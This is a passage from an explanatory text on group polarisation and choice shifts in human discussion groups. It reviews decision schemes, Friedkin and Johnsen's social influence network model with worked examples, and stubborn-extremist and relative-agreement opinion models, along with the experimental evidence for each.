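A decision scheme assumes that the group reaches a decision. *Effect of Group Means on the Probability of Consensus* (Arima, 2014) compared groups that agreed with groups that did not. The participants were 269 Japanese women, including nurses, students and homemakers, in 56 groups of four and 9 groups of five. Each group had an hour to discuss ten statements about women in the workforce and agree on a position on each, but could record a split decision if it failed. Arima counted a group as reaching consensus only if it agreed on all ten. Each woman also answered the same questions privately before and after the discussion.

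In the groups that reached consensus, private opinions polarised in the direction of the group's initial leaning. In the groups that failed to agree, opinions became more conservative if members had started close together, whatever the group's initial mean. Arima calls this depolarisation because the women as a whole leaned slightly liberal, with an average total of 43.6 on a scale whose midpoint was 40. By the definition used so far, it was depolarisation only in groups that started on the liberal side, because a group that began below 40 and became more conservative was moving away from neutral.

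Agreement may not have caused the difference. Arima did not assign groups to agree or disagree, and a discussion in which people find one another persuasive is likely to produce both consensus and a shift. Groups with more liberal initial means were also more likely to reach consensus. A group was classed as disagreeing if it left even one statement unresolved, so some of those groups may have agreed about almost everything.

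Members' opinions also came closer together whether or not their group reached consensus. The average variance within groups fell from 12.5 to 8.8, while the groups moved further apart. Discussion therefore changed people's private answers even when there was no unanimous decision to adopt. A rule for producing a final decision cannot explain this change by itself.

### Private opinions after the decision

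The main difficulty with decision schemes as an explanation of polarisation is that they can explain a group's decision but not why outvoted members would change their minds. A member who favours 2 can accept a majority decision of 7 and still privately favour 2. Yet private opinions also shifted in Stoner's experiment, and in other studies the change lasted for weeks.

Kerr and colleagues reply that critics have misunderstood what a decision scheme is. In their view, it summarises everything that happens between the members' initial preferences and the group's decision, including persuasion, conformity and the recall of information. This answers the charge that the theory reduces discussion to a vote, but it also means that we cannot infer how members influenced one another from the fact that majority rule fits the data. Crott, Werner and Hoffmann, in *Probabilistic model opinion change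 considering distance alternatives*, likewise point out that researchers do not usually design decision schemes to describe or predict the process itself.

*A comparison of normative and interactional explanations of group decision-making* (1982) tested Davis's theory against a model based on the favourable and unfavourable comments members make about each option. The researchers predicted that decision schemes would affect the outcome through these comments, and their results largely supported this. A majority may therefore win partly because of what its members say in the discussion, which may also gain it supporters. Gabbay and colleagues have since developed models in which the majority itself forms during the discussion.

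People may also adopt the group's decision as their own preference after the group has made it. In Jerold Hale's 1984 dissertation, group decisions shifted only when the choice dilemmas were relatively unambiguous, and in those conditions individuals' later choices moved towards the group's. Hale took this as a sign of persuasion. Ambrus and colleagues found something similar with money at stake. In the lottery task, people made their next secret choice in a different group, before any discussion there. They moved towards their previous group's decision by about 0.4 of a safe choice for each safe choice that had separated them from it. They had little reason to please people they had just left, so their preferences had probably changed.

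The members who moved most were those who started at the extremes. Some of that movement may be regression to the mean, because a person who makes an unusually daring choice by chance will tend to make a more ordinary one next time. But if the rest is real, it suggests how a decision rule could cause a lasting shift. In the group at 2, 7, 7, 8 and 8, the majority settles on 7, and afterwards the person at 2 moves 40% of the way towards it, to 4. If the other four keep their opinions, the mean of the members' private opinions rises from 6.4 to 6.8. The rule explains the direction of that person's move, but its size depends on how far they accept the group's decision as a reason to change their mind.

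## How does Friedkin explain shifts by unequal influence?

In the last example, the person at 2 moved 40% of the way towards the group's decision. Someone more stubborn might have stayed at 2, and someone less sure might have moved all the way to 7. The sociologist Noah Friedkin traces choice shifts to these differences. If the members with high opinions move little and those with low opinions move a lot, the group's mean rises, even if nobody offers a new argument or calls a vote.

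Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen extended an older family of averaging models to calculate the size of a shift. In 1956 John French assumed that people give equal weight to every opinion that influences them. Frank Harary let people weight their own opinion differently in 1959, and Morris DeGroot allowed any set of weights in 1974. In these models, a group whose members can all influence one another, directly or through others, normally ends in complete agreement. Real groups often still disagree after discussion, and *Social influence and opinions* (Friedkin and Johnsen, 1990) allows for this by giving each person a lasting attachment to their initial opinion. Friedkin and Johnsen showed that the three older models are limiting cases of their own, in which this attachment shrinks to zero.

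### The model term by term

At each step of the discussion, every member forms a new opinion:

yᵢ(t+1) = aᵢ[wᵢ₁y₁(t) + wᵢ₂y₂(t) + … + wᵢₙyₙ(t)] + (1 − aᵢ)yᵢ(1)

Here yᵢ(t) is person i's opinion at step t, and yᵢ(1) is the opinion they brought to the discussion. The square brackets contain the same weighted average as in the simplest averaging model, and the self-weight wᵢᵢ is the weight that person i gives to their own opinion. The susceptibility aᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on this average. The remaining weight, 1 − aᵢ, goes to the person's initial opinion, which pulls them back towards it at every step.

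The 1990 version gave everyone the same susceptibility. Friedkin and Johnsen later let it vary between people and tied it to self-weight:

aᵢ = 1 − wᵢᵢ

Someone with a self-weight of 0.8 therefore has a susceptibility of 0.2. A person with a self-weight of 1 never changes their opinion, while the others entirely determine the opinion of a person with a self-weight of 0. This link between self-weight and susceptibility is an assumption, since people might be confident of their present opinion without being attached to the one they arrived with. It is practical because researchers only have to measure the weights.

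Suppose that two people start at 8 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Person 1 has a self-weight of 0.8 and person 2 has a self-weight of 0.4, so their susceptibilities are 0.2 and 0.6. After one step their opinions are:

person 1: 0.2 × (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2) + 0.8 × 8 = 7.76

person 2: 0.6 × (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2) + 0.4 × 2 = 4.16

Repeating the calculation with the new opinions gives the rest of the discussion:

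| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| After one step | 7.76 | 4.16 | 5.96 |
| After two steps | 7.81 | 4.59 | 6.20 |
| After three steps | 7.83 | 4.71 | 6.27 |
| Settled | 7.85 | 4.77 | 6.31 |

The mean has risen by 1.31 because person 2 conceded far more than person 1. About half of the original gap between them remains. Under DeGroot's model, the same weights would bring both to 6.5. *Influence Networks* (2011), a teaching chapter on the mathematics, states that in this simpler case person 1's share of the final opinion is the weight that person 2 gives to person 1, divided by the sum of the weights that each gives to the other. Here that share is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or three-quarters.

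For larger groups it is easier to write all the equations at once:

y(t+1) = AWy(t) + (I − A)y(1)

Here y(t) is the list of all members' opinions at step t, and W is the influence network, in which each row holds the weights one member gives. A is a table with the members' susceptibilities down its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. I is the identity matrix, which has ones down its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and leaves any list it multiplies unchanged.

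When opinions have stopped changing, y(t+1) and y(t) are the same list, y. This makes it possible to find the end of the discussion without calculating every step:

y = AWy + (I − A)y(1)

(I − AW)y = (I − A)y(1)

y = Vy(1), where V = (I − AW)⁻¹(I − A)

Opinions are sure to settle if every member's susceptibility is above 0 and below 1. Each row of V then shows how much of one person's final opinion comes from each member's initial opinion. The average of a column is that member's total influence on the group:

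| | From person 1's initial opinion | From person 2's initial opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1's final opinion | 0.974 | 0.026 |
| Person 2's final opinion | 0.462 | 0.538 |
| Average, or total influence | 0.718 | 0.282 |

Total influence includes influence that passes through other people, so it can differ greatly from the weights in W. *Influence Networks* illustrates this with nine people in a model without attachment to initial opinions. Person 9 gives a tenth of their weight to each of persons 7 and 8, but the initial opinions of those two have no effect on where person 9 settles, because in the long run both only reflect other people's opinions. Person 3 gets no weight from person 9 but supplies about 8% of person 9's final opinion. To tell who moved a group, we therefore have to work through the chains of influence as well as ask members whom they listened to.

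Modellers disagree about what the changing opinion represents. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of such models, describes the initial opinion as private and fixed, and the changing opinion as the one a person expresses. On that reading, a group's expressed opinions could shift while its members' private opinions stayed the same. Friedkin applies the model to people's actual attitudes, so their private answers after a discussion are a fair test of it.

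### From unequal influence to a choice shift

Let c₁ to cₙ be the members' total influence and y₁ to yₙ their initial opinions. The final mean is the sum of each initial opinion multiplied by its holder's total influence. The initial mean is the same sum with a weight of 1/n for everybody. Subtracting one from the other gives the choice shift:

choice shift = (c₁ − 1/n)y₁ + (c₂ − 1/n)y₂ + … + (cₙ − 1/n)yₙ

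In the example, the shift is (0.718 − 0.5) × 8 + (0.282 − 0.5) × 2, or 1.31. The more a member's influence exceeds an equal share, the more they pull the mean towards their own opinion.

Because the shares of influence add up to 1, their average is 1/n, and the formula becomes:

choice shift = n × covariance of total influence and initial opinion

The mean rises if the more influential members tend to hold the higher opinions, which makes the covariance positive, and falls if they tend to hold the lower ones, which makes it negative. The covariance is the product of how unequal the members' influence is, how much their opinions differ, and how strongly influence and opinion are correlated. If any of these is zero, the mean does not change.

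If the two people swap opinions, the stubborn person 1 starts at 2 and person 2 starts at 8. They settle at 2.15 and 5.23, and the mean falls from 5 to 3.69. The group still starts with one person at 8 and one at 2, but the shift has reversed. A decision scheme that depends only on starting positions would predict the same outcome in both cases.

If the neutral point is 4, the rise to 6.31 is group polarisation but the fall to 3.69 is not. The model does not use the neutral point.

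Unequal influence doesn't always move the mean, even when the most extreme people have the most influence. *Influence Networks* gives an eight-person example from a 1997 paper by Friedkin and Johnsen. The members form two camps, with opinions of 0, 25, 45 and 50 in one and 50, 55, 75 and 100 in the other. Everyone has a susceptibility of 0.5, people mostly listen to their own camp, and each camp gives the most weight to its most extreme member. We can calculate from the table of total effects that the people at 0 and 100 each have about 21% of the total influence, while the other six have about 10% each. The two most influential people are on opposite sides, so their effects cancel and the mean stays at 50.

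Within each camp, however, the more extreme members have more influence. The lower camp's mean falls from 30 to about 24, and the upper camp's rises from 70 to about 76. The two people who started at 50 end up at 38 and 62. Averaging alone thus produces bi-polarisation without a choice shift.

### The argument of 1999

In two-person groups like the one above, total influence is equal only if the self-weights are exactly equal. In larger groups, equality requires even stricter conditions. Some shift should therefore occur in almost any discussion among people who disagree. Friedkin makes this claim in a 1999 article, calling choice shifts "a ubiquitous product" of the inequalities of influence that emerge when people discuss an issue.

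Friedkin also ties choice shifts to long-standing sociological research on status structures, which studies how groups come to defer to some members more than others. If a committee defers to its most senior member, that person's initial opinion will have a large effect on where the committee ends up. We should then be able to predict the shift from members' influence and initial opinions. The same committee should shift up on one issue and down on another if its senior member starts above the group's mean on the first and below it on the second.

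Later evidence suggests that groups build up such inequalities as they work together. Friedkin, Jia and Bullo (2016), in *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power*, proposed that people who had a lot of influence on one issue become more confident and less open to influence on the next, while people who had little become more accommodating. In the theory's simplest version, a member's self-weight on the next issue equals their total influence on the current one. In a simulated group of six with stable relationships, one member eventually became completely closed to influence and dominated the group.

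To test this, they gave 30 groups of four undergraduates a series of 15 choice dilemmas in random order. For each extra 0.1 of average influence members had on past issues, their self-weight was about 0.05 higher on the second issue and about 0.17 higher on the last. Members also became more likely to refuse all influence as the series went on. Some of this may reflect fixed differences in stubbornness, since an average over many issues measures a lasting trait better than a single observation does. Either way, influence was persistently unequal, as Friedkin's explanation of choice shifts requires.

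As one person's total influence approaches 1, the shift approaches the distance between that person's initial opinion and the group's mean. A dominant member who starts two points above the mean will raise it by nearly two points. Concentrated influence makes large shifts possible, but it does not make those shifts more likely to go in the direction the group already leaned.

This may be why Friedkin found so little group polarisation in his own 1999 experiment. Gabbay and colleagues point out that the groups shifted from their initial means by a statistically significant amount, but not consistently towards the extreme. If influence is not regularly connected with extremity, shifts in opposite directions will largely cancel out when researchers average over many groups. The result therefore doesn't support unequal influence as an explanation of the many experiments in which groups did polarise.

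### Tests on real discussions

Friedkin and Johnsen added one step to the standard experiment by asking participants, after the discussion, how far the others had influenced their opinion and how this influence was divided among them. In the 2016 version, each person distributed 100 units between themselves and the other three members. Someone who kept 60 units and gave 30 to one member and 10 to another had a self-weight of 0.6. These answers give W, and A follows from the assumption that a person's susceptibility is 1 minus their self-weight. W and A together determine V. The researchers could then multiply V by the initial opinions to predict everyone's final opinion, without adjusting anything to fit the outcome.

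Friedkin and Johnsen (2011), in *Assessing the Model*, applied this method to groups of two, three and four people. They first tested implications of the theory that hold whatever the weights are, so that errors in measuring influence could not affect the test. They also compared the model's accuracy with that of a baseline in which everyone converges on the initial mean. Finally, they calculated which susceptibilities would best fit the data and checked whether these matched the self-weights people had reported.

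The baseline is sensible for this subject because it always predicts a choice shift of zero. But it also predicts complete agreement, so a model can beat it just by letting people keep disagreeing, even if it predicts the movement of the mean badly. Friedkin and colleagues later described these experiments' findings on final opinions as positive, and reported that the model performed as well in the 2016 experiment as it had before.

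In that experiment, people answered the choice dilemmas on a scale from 0 to 100. The correlation between predicted and actual final opinions was 0.87, partly because people who start high tend to end high. The correlation between predicted and actual changes of opinion, which removes that advantage, was still 0.81. But a model could predict individuals this well and still miss a small shift in the group's mean, because small individual errors in the same direction can move the predicted mean by as much as a typical choice shift.

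Few models of opinion change have been tested on people as much as Friedkin's. Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics of opinion polarization*, count it among the few validated on small and medium-sized groups. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites a stronger statement by Friedkin and Francesco Bullo that no other model has undergone a sustained series of experiments with human subjects. Gabbay and colleagues, who prefer a different model, also call Friedkin's model the most extensively tested.

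They object, though, to how the experiments measure influence. People report the weights after the discussion, when they know how it ended. Someone who has moved from 20 to 70 can hardly say that the others had no influence, so their reported susceptibility partly reflects the movement it is supposed to predict. They may also credit more influence to the group member they ended up closest to. The correlation of 0.81 is therefore probably higher, by an unknown amount, than it would have been if researchers had measured influence beforehand. In their own experiment, Gabbay and colleagues instead set the weights according to who could send messages to whom, and fitted a few parameters that were the same for all groups.

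The outcomes of the 450 discussions raise a further problem. About 37% ended in disagreement, 32% in consensus on an opinion that at least one member had held from the start, and 31% in consensus on an opinion that nobody had held at first. In the model, a member with a self-weight above zero can join an exact consensus only on their own initial opinion, because that opinion otherwise keeps them at least slightly away from the consensus. A consensus on a new opinion therefore requires all four members to have a self-weight of zero.

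People did not report anything like that. Their average self-weight across the discussions after the first issue was about 0.64. If four people all had this self-weight and divided the rest equally, the model would shrink the differences between them by only about a fifth. Initial opinions in a typical group spanned 50 points, so final opinions would span about 39. Self-weights varied a lot, and groups that agreed presumably included people with much lower ones. Some members may also have rounded away a small remaining difference. Even so, it is hard to see how almost a third of the discussions could have ended in a new consensus if the reported weights were accurate and the model were complete.

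When Friedkin and colleagues predicted final opinions from both the model's forecast and the person's initial opinion, the initial opinion received a negative weight of about -0.28, so people tended to end up further from their initial opinions than the model predicted. The pressure to agree may have moved them more than they acknowledged, or the model may make its members too attached to their initial opinions by tying susceptibility to self-weight. For choice shifts, the error matters most if it is uneven. If people on one side of the mean underestimate how much they gave way, the model will also get the shift wrong.

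### Why the theory needs influential extremists

Friedkin and Johnsen argue that an explanation of choice shift would also explain group polarisation, because every case of polarisation is a choice shift. This is true of each individual group, but it does not explain why the influential members are so often on the extreme side.

The covariance formula implies that polarisation will be common across many groups only if people further from neutral than their colleagues usually have more influence. They might, for example, be more confident or harder to persuade. But the formula is equally consistent with moderates having more influence, in which case discussion would usually make groups less extreme.

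*Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* points out that assuming extreme members always have more influence would predict polarisation in every like-minded group. Yet the "chauvinist" groups in Myers and Lamm's study showed no significant shift, and the football bettors showed one on only one side of the bet. The verbal theories face the same difficulty. Friedkin's model does not make this assumption. Depending on the influence weights in a particular group, it predicts polarisation, the opposite or no shift. However, the experiments obtain these weights from the participants after the discussion, so the theory can explain a group's shift but cannot forecast it until someone can measure or predict influence in advance.

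In Friedkin's model, the group's mean opinion cannot change if every two members give each other equal weight and everyone is equally susceptible, because any two people's effects on each other cancel out. In 1999, Friedkin therefore attributed departures from the mean to unequal weights. Gabbay and colleagues reply that majority influence might explain the same shifts. They suggest that a cluster of people with similar opinions might have drawn in the rest, as other experiments had found, even if no individual was especially influential.

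Moving people between positions would help separate these explanations. The earlier group held opinions of 2, 7, 7, 8 and 8, with a mean of 6.4. If the cluster near 7 and 8 determines the result, the mean should rise whoever holds the opinion of 2. If individual influence determines it, the mean should fall when the most influential person is at 2 and rise when that person is at 8. In the lottery experiment by Ambrus and colleagues, both position and identity helped explain whose choices were close to the group's, which suggests that the two may operate together.

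Like the simplest averaging model, a model with unequal influence cannot produce a final opinion outside the group's initial range, because the weights in each row of V add up to 1. According to Friedkin's *Social Influence Network Theory*, a paper on how to modify influence in groups, a group can therefore settle on its initial mean, another compromise or one member's opinion, or its members can continue to disagree. Friedkin concludes that a group needs some variety of opinion at the start to examine an issue properly.

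Many of the classic results stay within this limit. But in this model, the four friends who each started at +1 and then exchanged different arguments would stay at +1 instead of reaching +7, because the average of identical opinions is the same opinion. The model also cannot explain juries that award more than any member first proposed. Groups whose members agree from the start are therefore a particularly clean test. If their opinions consistently become more extreme when they talk, something other than unequal influence must be responsible.

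Friedkin and Johnsen's 1990 framework allows the outside conditions behind people's opinions, and not only the opinions of others, to change during the discussion. New information could then take a whole group beyond its starting range. The standard model keeps these conditions fixed, however, so a researcher who lets them vary to explain a shift has added a second cause.

### Algebra before simulation

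Most of these conclusions follow from a few lines of algebra, and Friedkin prefers mathematical analysis to simulation. In the paper on modifying influence, he says that one of scientists' "more useful prejudices" is to treat simulation as a last resort, for when mathematical analysis has failed or looks impossible. He had started work on a simulation of opinion change, but gave it up when he found that a simpler mathematical model would do.

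The remark was partly a response to the field's history. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson examined a broad class of mathematical models and was frustrated to find that they all ended in consensus, so he turned to simulation to explain why people go on disagreeing. Other psychologists did the same. Friedkin thought an important contribution of his theory was that one solvable equation could produce both agreement and disagreement.

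The algebraic formula for the choice shift proves that equal influence leaves the mean unchanged in every possible group, whereas simulating a thousand groups could only provide evidence for this. The formula also identifies the quantity a researcher should measure, the covariance between influence and opinion. In a simulation with many rules, it can be hard to tell which of them produced the result.

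The same paper nevertheless uses simulated changes of mind to study influence in school-board policy groups, and the later work with Jia and Bullo relies on computation to track influence from one issue to the next. The solution y = Vy(1) requires the weights to stay fixed while people talk. If people give less weight to opinions far from their own, or become harder to move as their opinions become more extreme, the weights change with every exchange and no single V describes the whole discussion. A modeller can sometimes prove general results about such a group, but usually has to simulate it to find out where its members' opinions end up.

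## Why might extreme members have more influence?

Friedkin's covariance formula implies that discussion will usually make groups more extreme only if members with more extreme opinions tend to have more influence. One possible reason is that they are harder to persuade, which would give them more influence even if they were no more eloquent or respected than their colleagues.

### Stubborn extremists

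Turner and Smaldino call this idea stubborn extremism. Their model measures opinions from -1 to +1, with 0 as the neutral point, and multiplies each change of opinion by 1 minus the extremity of the person's present opinion:

new opinion = old opinion + pull × (1 − |old opinion|)

The pull is the change the other members would otherwise cause, and the vertical bars mean the sign does not matter. Someone at 0.2 or -0.2 moves by 80% of the pull, someone at 0.8 moves by 20%, and someone at exactly 1 never moves.

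Suppose that two people at 0.2 and 0.8 would each move halfway towards the other, a distance of 0.3:

person at 0.2: 0.2 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.44

person at 0.8: 0.8 − 0.3 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.74

The mean rises from 0.50 to 0.59. The pull is weaker in the full model. Each of the other members exerts a pull equal to the gap between the two opinions multiplied by 1 minus that gap, and the total pull is half the average of these. In the example, the total pull is 0.12 instead of 0.3, so one step moves the pair to about 0.30 and 0.78.

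If two people's opinions are more than 1 apart, the multiplier turns negative and their opinions move further apart. Turner and Smaldino took the rule from a model that Andreas Flache and Michael Macy published in 2011 to explain how a population splits into opposed camps. Members of a like-minded group are never that far apart, so this repulsion doesn't affect them.

Turner and Smaldino used simulation, but simple algebra shows where such a group should end up. Two members pull each other equally in opposite directions, and each accepts a share of that pull proportional to their own distance from the extreme. In a very small step, the moderate's distance therefore shrinks by the same percentage as the extremist's grows, so the product of the two distances stays the same. In the example, the distances are 0.8 and 0.2, so the product is 0.16. The pair can agree only where both distances are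 0.4, at an opinion of 0.6.

The same reasoning applies to a larger group in which everyone hears everyone. Its members converge on a position whose distance from the extreme is the geometric mean of their initial distances. Because a geometric mean is smaller than the ordinary mean unless all the numbers are equal, any like-minded group with some initial disagreement must polarise.

This makes it possible to say how far a particular group will shift, which the verbal theories could not. The table returns to the two groups that had the same mean on a scale from -5 to +5:

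| Initial opinions | Initial mean | Final mean under stubborn extremism | Final mean under majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1, +4 | 1.75 | 2.17 | 1 |
| +2, +2, +2, +1 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 2 |

The two explanations differ most in their predictions for groups with one enthusiast among moderates. If extremity makes people stubborn, the enthusiast will pull the moderates up, but if the majority decides, the enthusiast will give in. Experimenters could learn more by forming many such groups than by making another comparison of pooled means.

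The certainty of the prediction is also a weakness. Gabbay objected that if extremists had more influence, every like-minded group would polarise, and this objection applies fully to the model. The "chauvinist" groups did not shift, so they are a counterexample unless their members already agreed almost completely.

### A larger leaning and a larger shift

Turner and Smaldino simulated groups of 25 agents, drawing their initial opinions from a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25. Groups with a higher initial mean shifted more, but the shift was smaller again at a mean of 0.8. They explain that a group with a higher mean contains more extremists to influence the others, until few moderates are left to shift.

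The algebra gives the same pattern. When disagreement is small, the shift is roughly the variance of the initial opinions divided by twice the distance between their mean and the extreme. It grows as the mean gets closer to the extreme, but it can never exceed the remaining distance. The formula also implies that doubling the spread of opinion should make the shift about four times as large. This would be easier to test than the reversal, because shifts have to shrink near the end of a scale whatever causes them.

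Part of the simulated shift comes from how Turner and Smaldino set the starting opinions. They changed any draw above 1 to exactly 1, where the rule keeps an agent's opinion from changing. With a mean of 0.8, about five of the 25 agents start at 1. With a mean of 0.5, more than two groups in five contain at least one such agent, and with a mean of 0.2 hardly any do. In *Four studies of communicative, cognitive, and social factors in extremism and polarization*, Turner (2021) criticises other models for assuming that some people are totally closed to influence, but the agents that start at 1 are also totally closed to influence. Turner also acknowledges that real experiments use far fewer than 25 people, and says that the larger group made the shift appear in fewer steps.

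Experiments offer some support for the rising part of the curve. According to Turner and Smaldino, only two studies tested in detail whether groups with a stronger leaning shift further, one by Allan Teger and Dean Pruitt in 1967 and one by Myers and Arenson in 1972. Both found that they do. But nobody had established this for political opinions, and the French students shifted more on the item where they had leaned less, which is a reason for caution.

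### Confident extremists and uncertain moderates

Turner and Smaldino make stubbornness depend on extremity alone. Deffuant, Amblard and colleagues (2002), in *How can extremism prevail?*, treat a person's uncertainty as a separate quantity, so that someone can be extreme but unsure, or moderate but certain. In their relative agreement model, each agent has an opinion between -1 and +1 and a range of uncertainty on either side of it. When two agents meet, the influence of the speaker on the listener depends on how far their ranges overlap:

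relative agreement = (overlap ÷ speaker's uncertainty) − 1

If the relative agreement is above zero, the listener's opinion moves towards the speaker's. The size of the move is the gap between their opinions, multiplied by the relative agreement and by a constant that sets the speed of change. Otherwise the listener ignores the speaker. The listener's uncertainty moves towards the speaker's by the same rule.

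For example, an extremist might have an opinion of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, and a moderate an opinion of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 1.2. The extremist's range, from 0.9 to 1.1, lies entirely inside the moderate's, from -1 to 1.4. The overlap is 0.2, so the relative agreement is 0.2 ÷ 0.1 − 1 = 1. If the constant is 0.5, the moderate moves from 0.2 to 0.6 and its uncertainty falls to 0.65. When the moderate speaks, the same overlap is only a sixth of the speaker's uncertainty, so the extremist does not move. A moderate with an uncertainty of 0.4 would also ignore the extremist, because its range, from -0.2 to 0.6, would not overlap the extremist's.

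Deffuant and colleagues spread opinions evenly over the scale and gave a low uncertainty to equal numbers of agents at each end. The table shows single runs with 200 agents:

| Moderates' uncertainty | Share of extremists | What happened to the moderates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 96% stayed away from both extremes |
| 1.2 | 25% | 43% joined the positive extreme and 56% the negative one |
| 1.4 | 10% | 98% joined the negative extreme |
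| 1.4, with a new random draw | 10% | All but one stayed near the centre |

The victory of one extreme surprised the modellers, because both sides had started with the same number of extremists. The uncertain moderates first grew more certain as they gathered near the centre. By chance, this cluster lost contact with one extreme before the other, and then drifted towards the extreme that still influenced it. The drift is slow, so a simulation that stops too early will show a moderate consensus.

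The number of extremists affects the kind of outcome as well as the size of the shift. When the moderates are very uncertain, a few extremists can leave the whole population at one end or at the centre. A larger number on both sides keeps pulling the central cluster both ways and tends to split it. The model therefore predicts that bi-polarisation becomes more likely as the number of extremists grows, unless one side clearly outnumbers the other, which makes a one-sided outcome more common.

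These populations start with a mean close to neutral, so even a move of almost everybody to -1 is a large choice shift but not group polarisation in the sense of the experiments. Deffuant, Amblard and Weisbuch, in *Modelling Group Opinion Shift to Extreme*, brought the idea closer to the laboratory with a smoother version of the rule and a group of ten moderates and one extremist. The result depended on how certain they were:

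| Extremist's uncertainty | Moderates' uncertainty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.2 | The extremist attracts all ten moderates |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | The group agrees close to its initial average |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | The group breaks into clusters and does not agree |

In the model, an extreme member thus shifts the group only if that person is much more certain than the rest. Some like-minded groups may not shift because their extreme members are no more certain than anyone else. To use that explanation, a researcher has to measure certainty before the discussion. Inferring certainty from the absence of a shift would be as circular as inferring the argument pool from the shift.

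Deffuant, Amblard and Weisbuch were not satisfied with this account. It allows groups to end in disagreement, although many experiments required a consensus, and it conflicts with Moscovici's view that groups become extreme when all their members are strongly committed. They built another version in which members take more notice of people above them on the scale than of people below, as social comparison theory might suggest. That version produced shifts, though smaller ones, in groups whose members were all certain and which had no special extremist.

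### Are extreme people harder to move?

These models assume that extreme members are more confident or more stubborn than others, and that this gives them more influence. Researchers have found some support for each assumption, but mostly in separate studies.

There is fairly good evidence that extreme members are more confident. In *The Language of Extremity*, van Swol, Prahl and colleagues analysed transcripts of groups discussing whether the words "under God" should be in the American Pledge of Allegiance. The extreme members were more confident than the others and thought themselves more knowledgeable. Van Swol and Zhou's (2026) review, *Extremity and groups*, also describes extreme members as more confident and says they participate more. Deffuant, Amblard and Weisbuch cite older findings that the most extreme people are generally more certain, and that no shift towards the extreme occurs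 when they are not. These findings are close to what their model predicts.

Confidence does not guarantee influence. Van Swol and Zhou distinguish extreme members who go further in the direction their group favours from those who go against it, because groups may value the first kind and marginalise the second. In a like-minded group, the most extreme member will often be the kind the group values. If so, that member's influence comes partly from the group's approval, not just from stubbornness.

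The clearest measurements of how confidence affects influence come from factual questions. In *Social influence and the collective dynamics of opinion formation*, Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) asked 59 people 15 general-knowledge questions. Participants gave an estimate and rated their confidence from 1 to 6, then saw another person's estimate and confidence and could revise their own. They kept their estimate in 53% of cases, compromised in 43% and adopted the other person's in 4%. Most people who were more confident than their partner kept their estimate, except when the estimates were a moderate distance apart and the two confidence ratings were similar.

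In a separate group of 52 people, confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy, and only the highest confidence rating was a useful sign of a good answer. Confident people can therefore shift a group's answer whether or not that makes it more accurate. The experiment supports the link between confidence and influence, but it did not test whether extreme opinions make people more confident. An estimate of a river's length has no neutral point, so an unusually high estimate is not an extreme attitude.

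When Moussaïd and colleagues simulated repeated meetings among 52 people, a highly confident individual and a cluster of unsure people who happened to agree each attracted other people's opinions. Confident experts had to make up about 15% of the group to counteract a large majority of lay people. A lone extremist may therefore have less influence than a cluster of moderates, as majority rule predicts, even if each moderate is less confident.

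Evidence from discussions of attitudes is weaker. Turner and Smaldino cite *Opinion dynamics within a virtual small group* (Guazzini, Cini and colleagues, 2015) as finding that stubborn extremists drove opinions. In the experiment, five groups of ten strangers discussed animal experimentation in a chat room for 45 minutes and repeatedly rated their support for it from 0 to 100. Half of the 50 participants ended with the opinion they started with, and the researchers describe them as anchors for the two factions that formed.

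But Guazzini and colleagues found that people's opinions did not predict who changed and who did not, and neither did their personality, anxiety, trust in science or empathy for animals. The best predictors were measures of how people communicated, including how many negative messages they sent to the whole group and where they stood in the network of contacts. Extreme members may still have been more stubborn, because the study measured opinion as support from 0 to 100, which is not a measure of extremity. If people at both ends were equally stubborn, their opposite scores would hide the effect. The study therefore shows that many people are stubborn, but not whether extremity is the cause.

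Turner and Smaldino also mention work by John Zaller and Philip Converse on American voters who knew little about politics and were easily swayed. That work fits the idea that moderates are uncertain, but it provides little evidence about how firmly extremists hold their views in a small group.

The money experiments by Ambrus and colleagues are evidence against extreme members having more influence. Extreme members had little influence on gift decisions and changed their private choices most after lottery decisions. Even the most cautious member had only about an equal share of the influence over the lotteries.

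A fair test of whether extreme members are more stubborn has to account for how much further they have to move. If three people are at 0.2 and one is at 0.8, and all move to their average, the extreme member moves 0.45 and the others only 0.15, although everyone is equally open to influence. Researchers should therefore compare what share of the gap each person closes. They should also account for regression to the mean, which will make some people with extreme first answers look less stubborn than they are. In 2020 Turner and Smaldino knew of no study that had specifically examined how stubbornly held opinions relate to group polarisation, and a year later Turner wrote that experiments on group polarisation had yet to verify the explanation.

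Extreme members could also gain influence by talking more, even if they are no more stubborn than anyone else. *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions* (Moussaïd, Noriega Campero and Almaatouq, 2018) simulates conversations in which one person speaks at a time and only the listeners revise their opinions. In its example, three people start at 0.6, 0.3 and -0.8, with a mean of 0.03, and each listener moves 30% of the way towards the speaker. After the person at 0.3 speaks, the mean rises to 0.11. The group eventually settles around 0.2, although everyone gives everyone else the same weight.

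The speaking order in the example was random. If extreme members regularly speak more, as van Swol and Zhou's review suggests, their listeners' opinions will keep changing while the extreme members' opinions stay the same. An experimenter who only compared opinions before and after the meeting could easily mistake the effect of speaking more for stubbornness. Recording who spoke when would help to distinguish the two.

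### The same data and two explanations

Turner and Smaldino also tried to reproduce an experiment by Michael Mäs and Andreas Flache in which two camps exchanged prepared arguments. The camps became more extreme while they talked among themselves and converged once they talked with each other. Mäs and Flache had explained both changes with a model based on persuasive arguments. Turner and Smaldino report that stubborn extremism explains them about equally well, since in 100 simulations the average opinions of the two simulated camps also moved apart and then came together.

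Participants in each camp started with two arguments for their own side and one for the other, so the model gives everyone in a camp the same overall opinion. If each agent had only that one opinion, there would be no extreme member for the others to follow and the group would not shift. Turner and Smaldino therefore gave each agent twelve opinions, one for each argument in the experiment. Arguments the agent knew at the start had a strength of a third, with opposite signs for the two sides, and the others had a strength of zero. They calculated the agent's overall opinion from the balance of the twelve.

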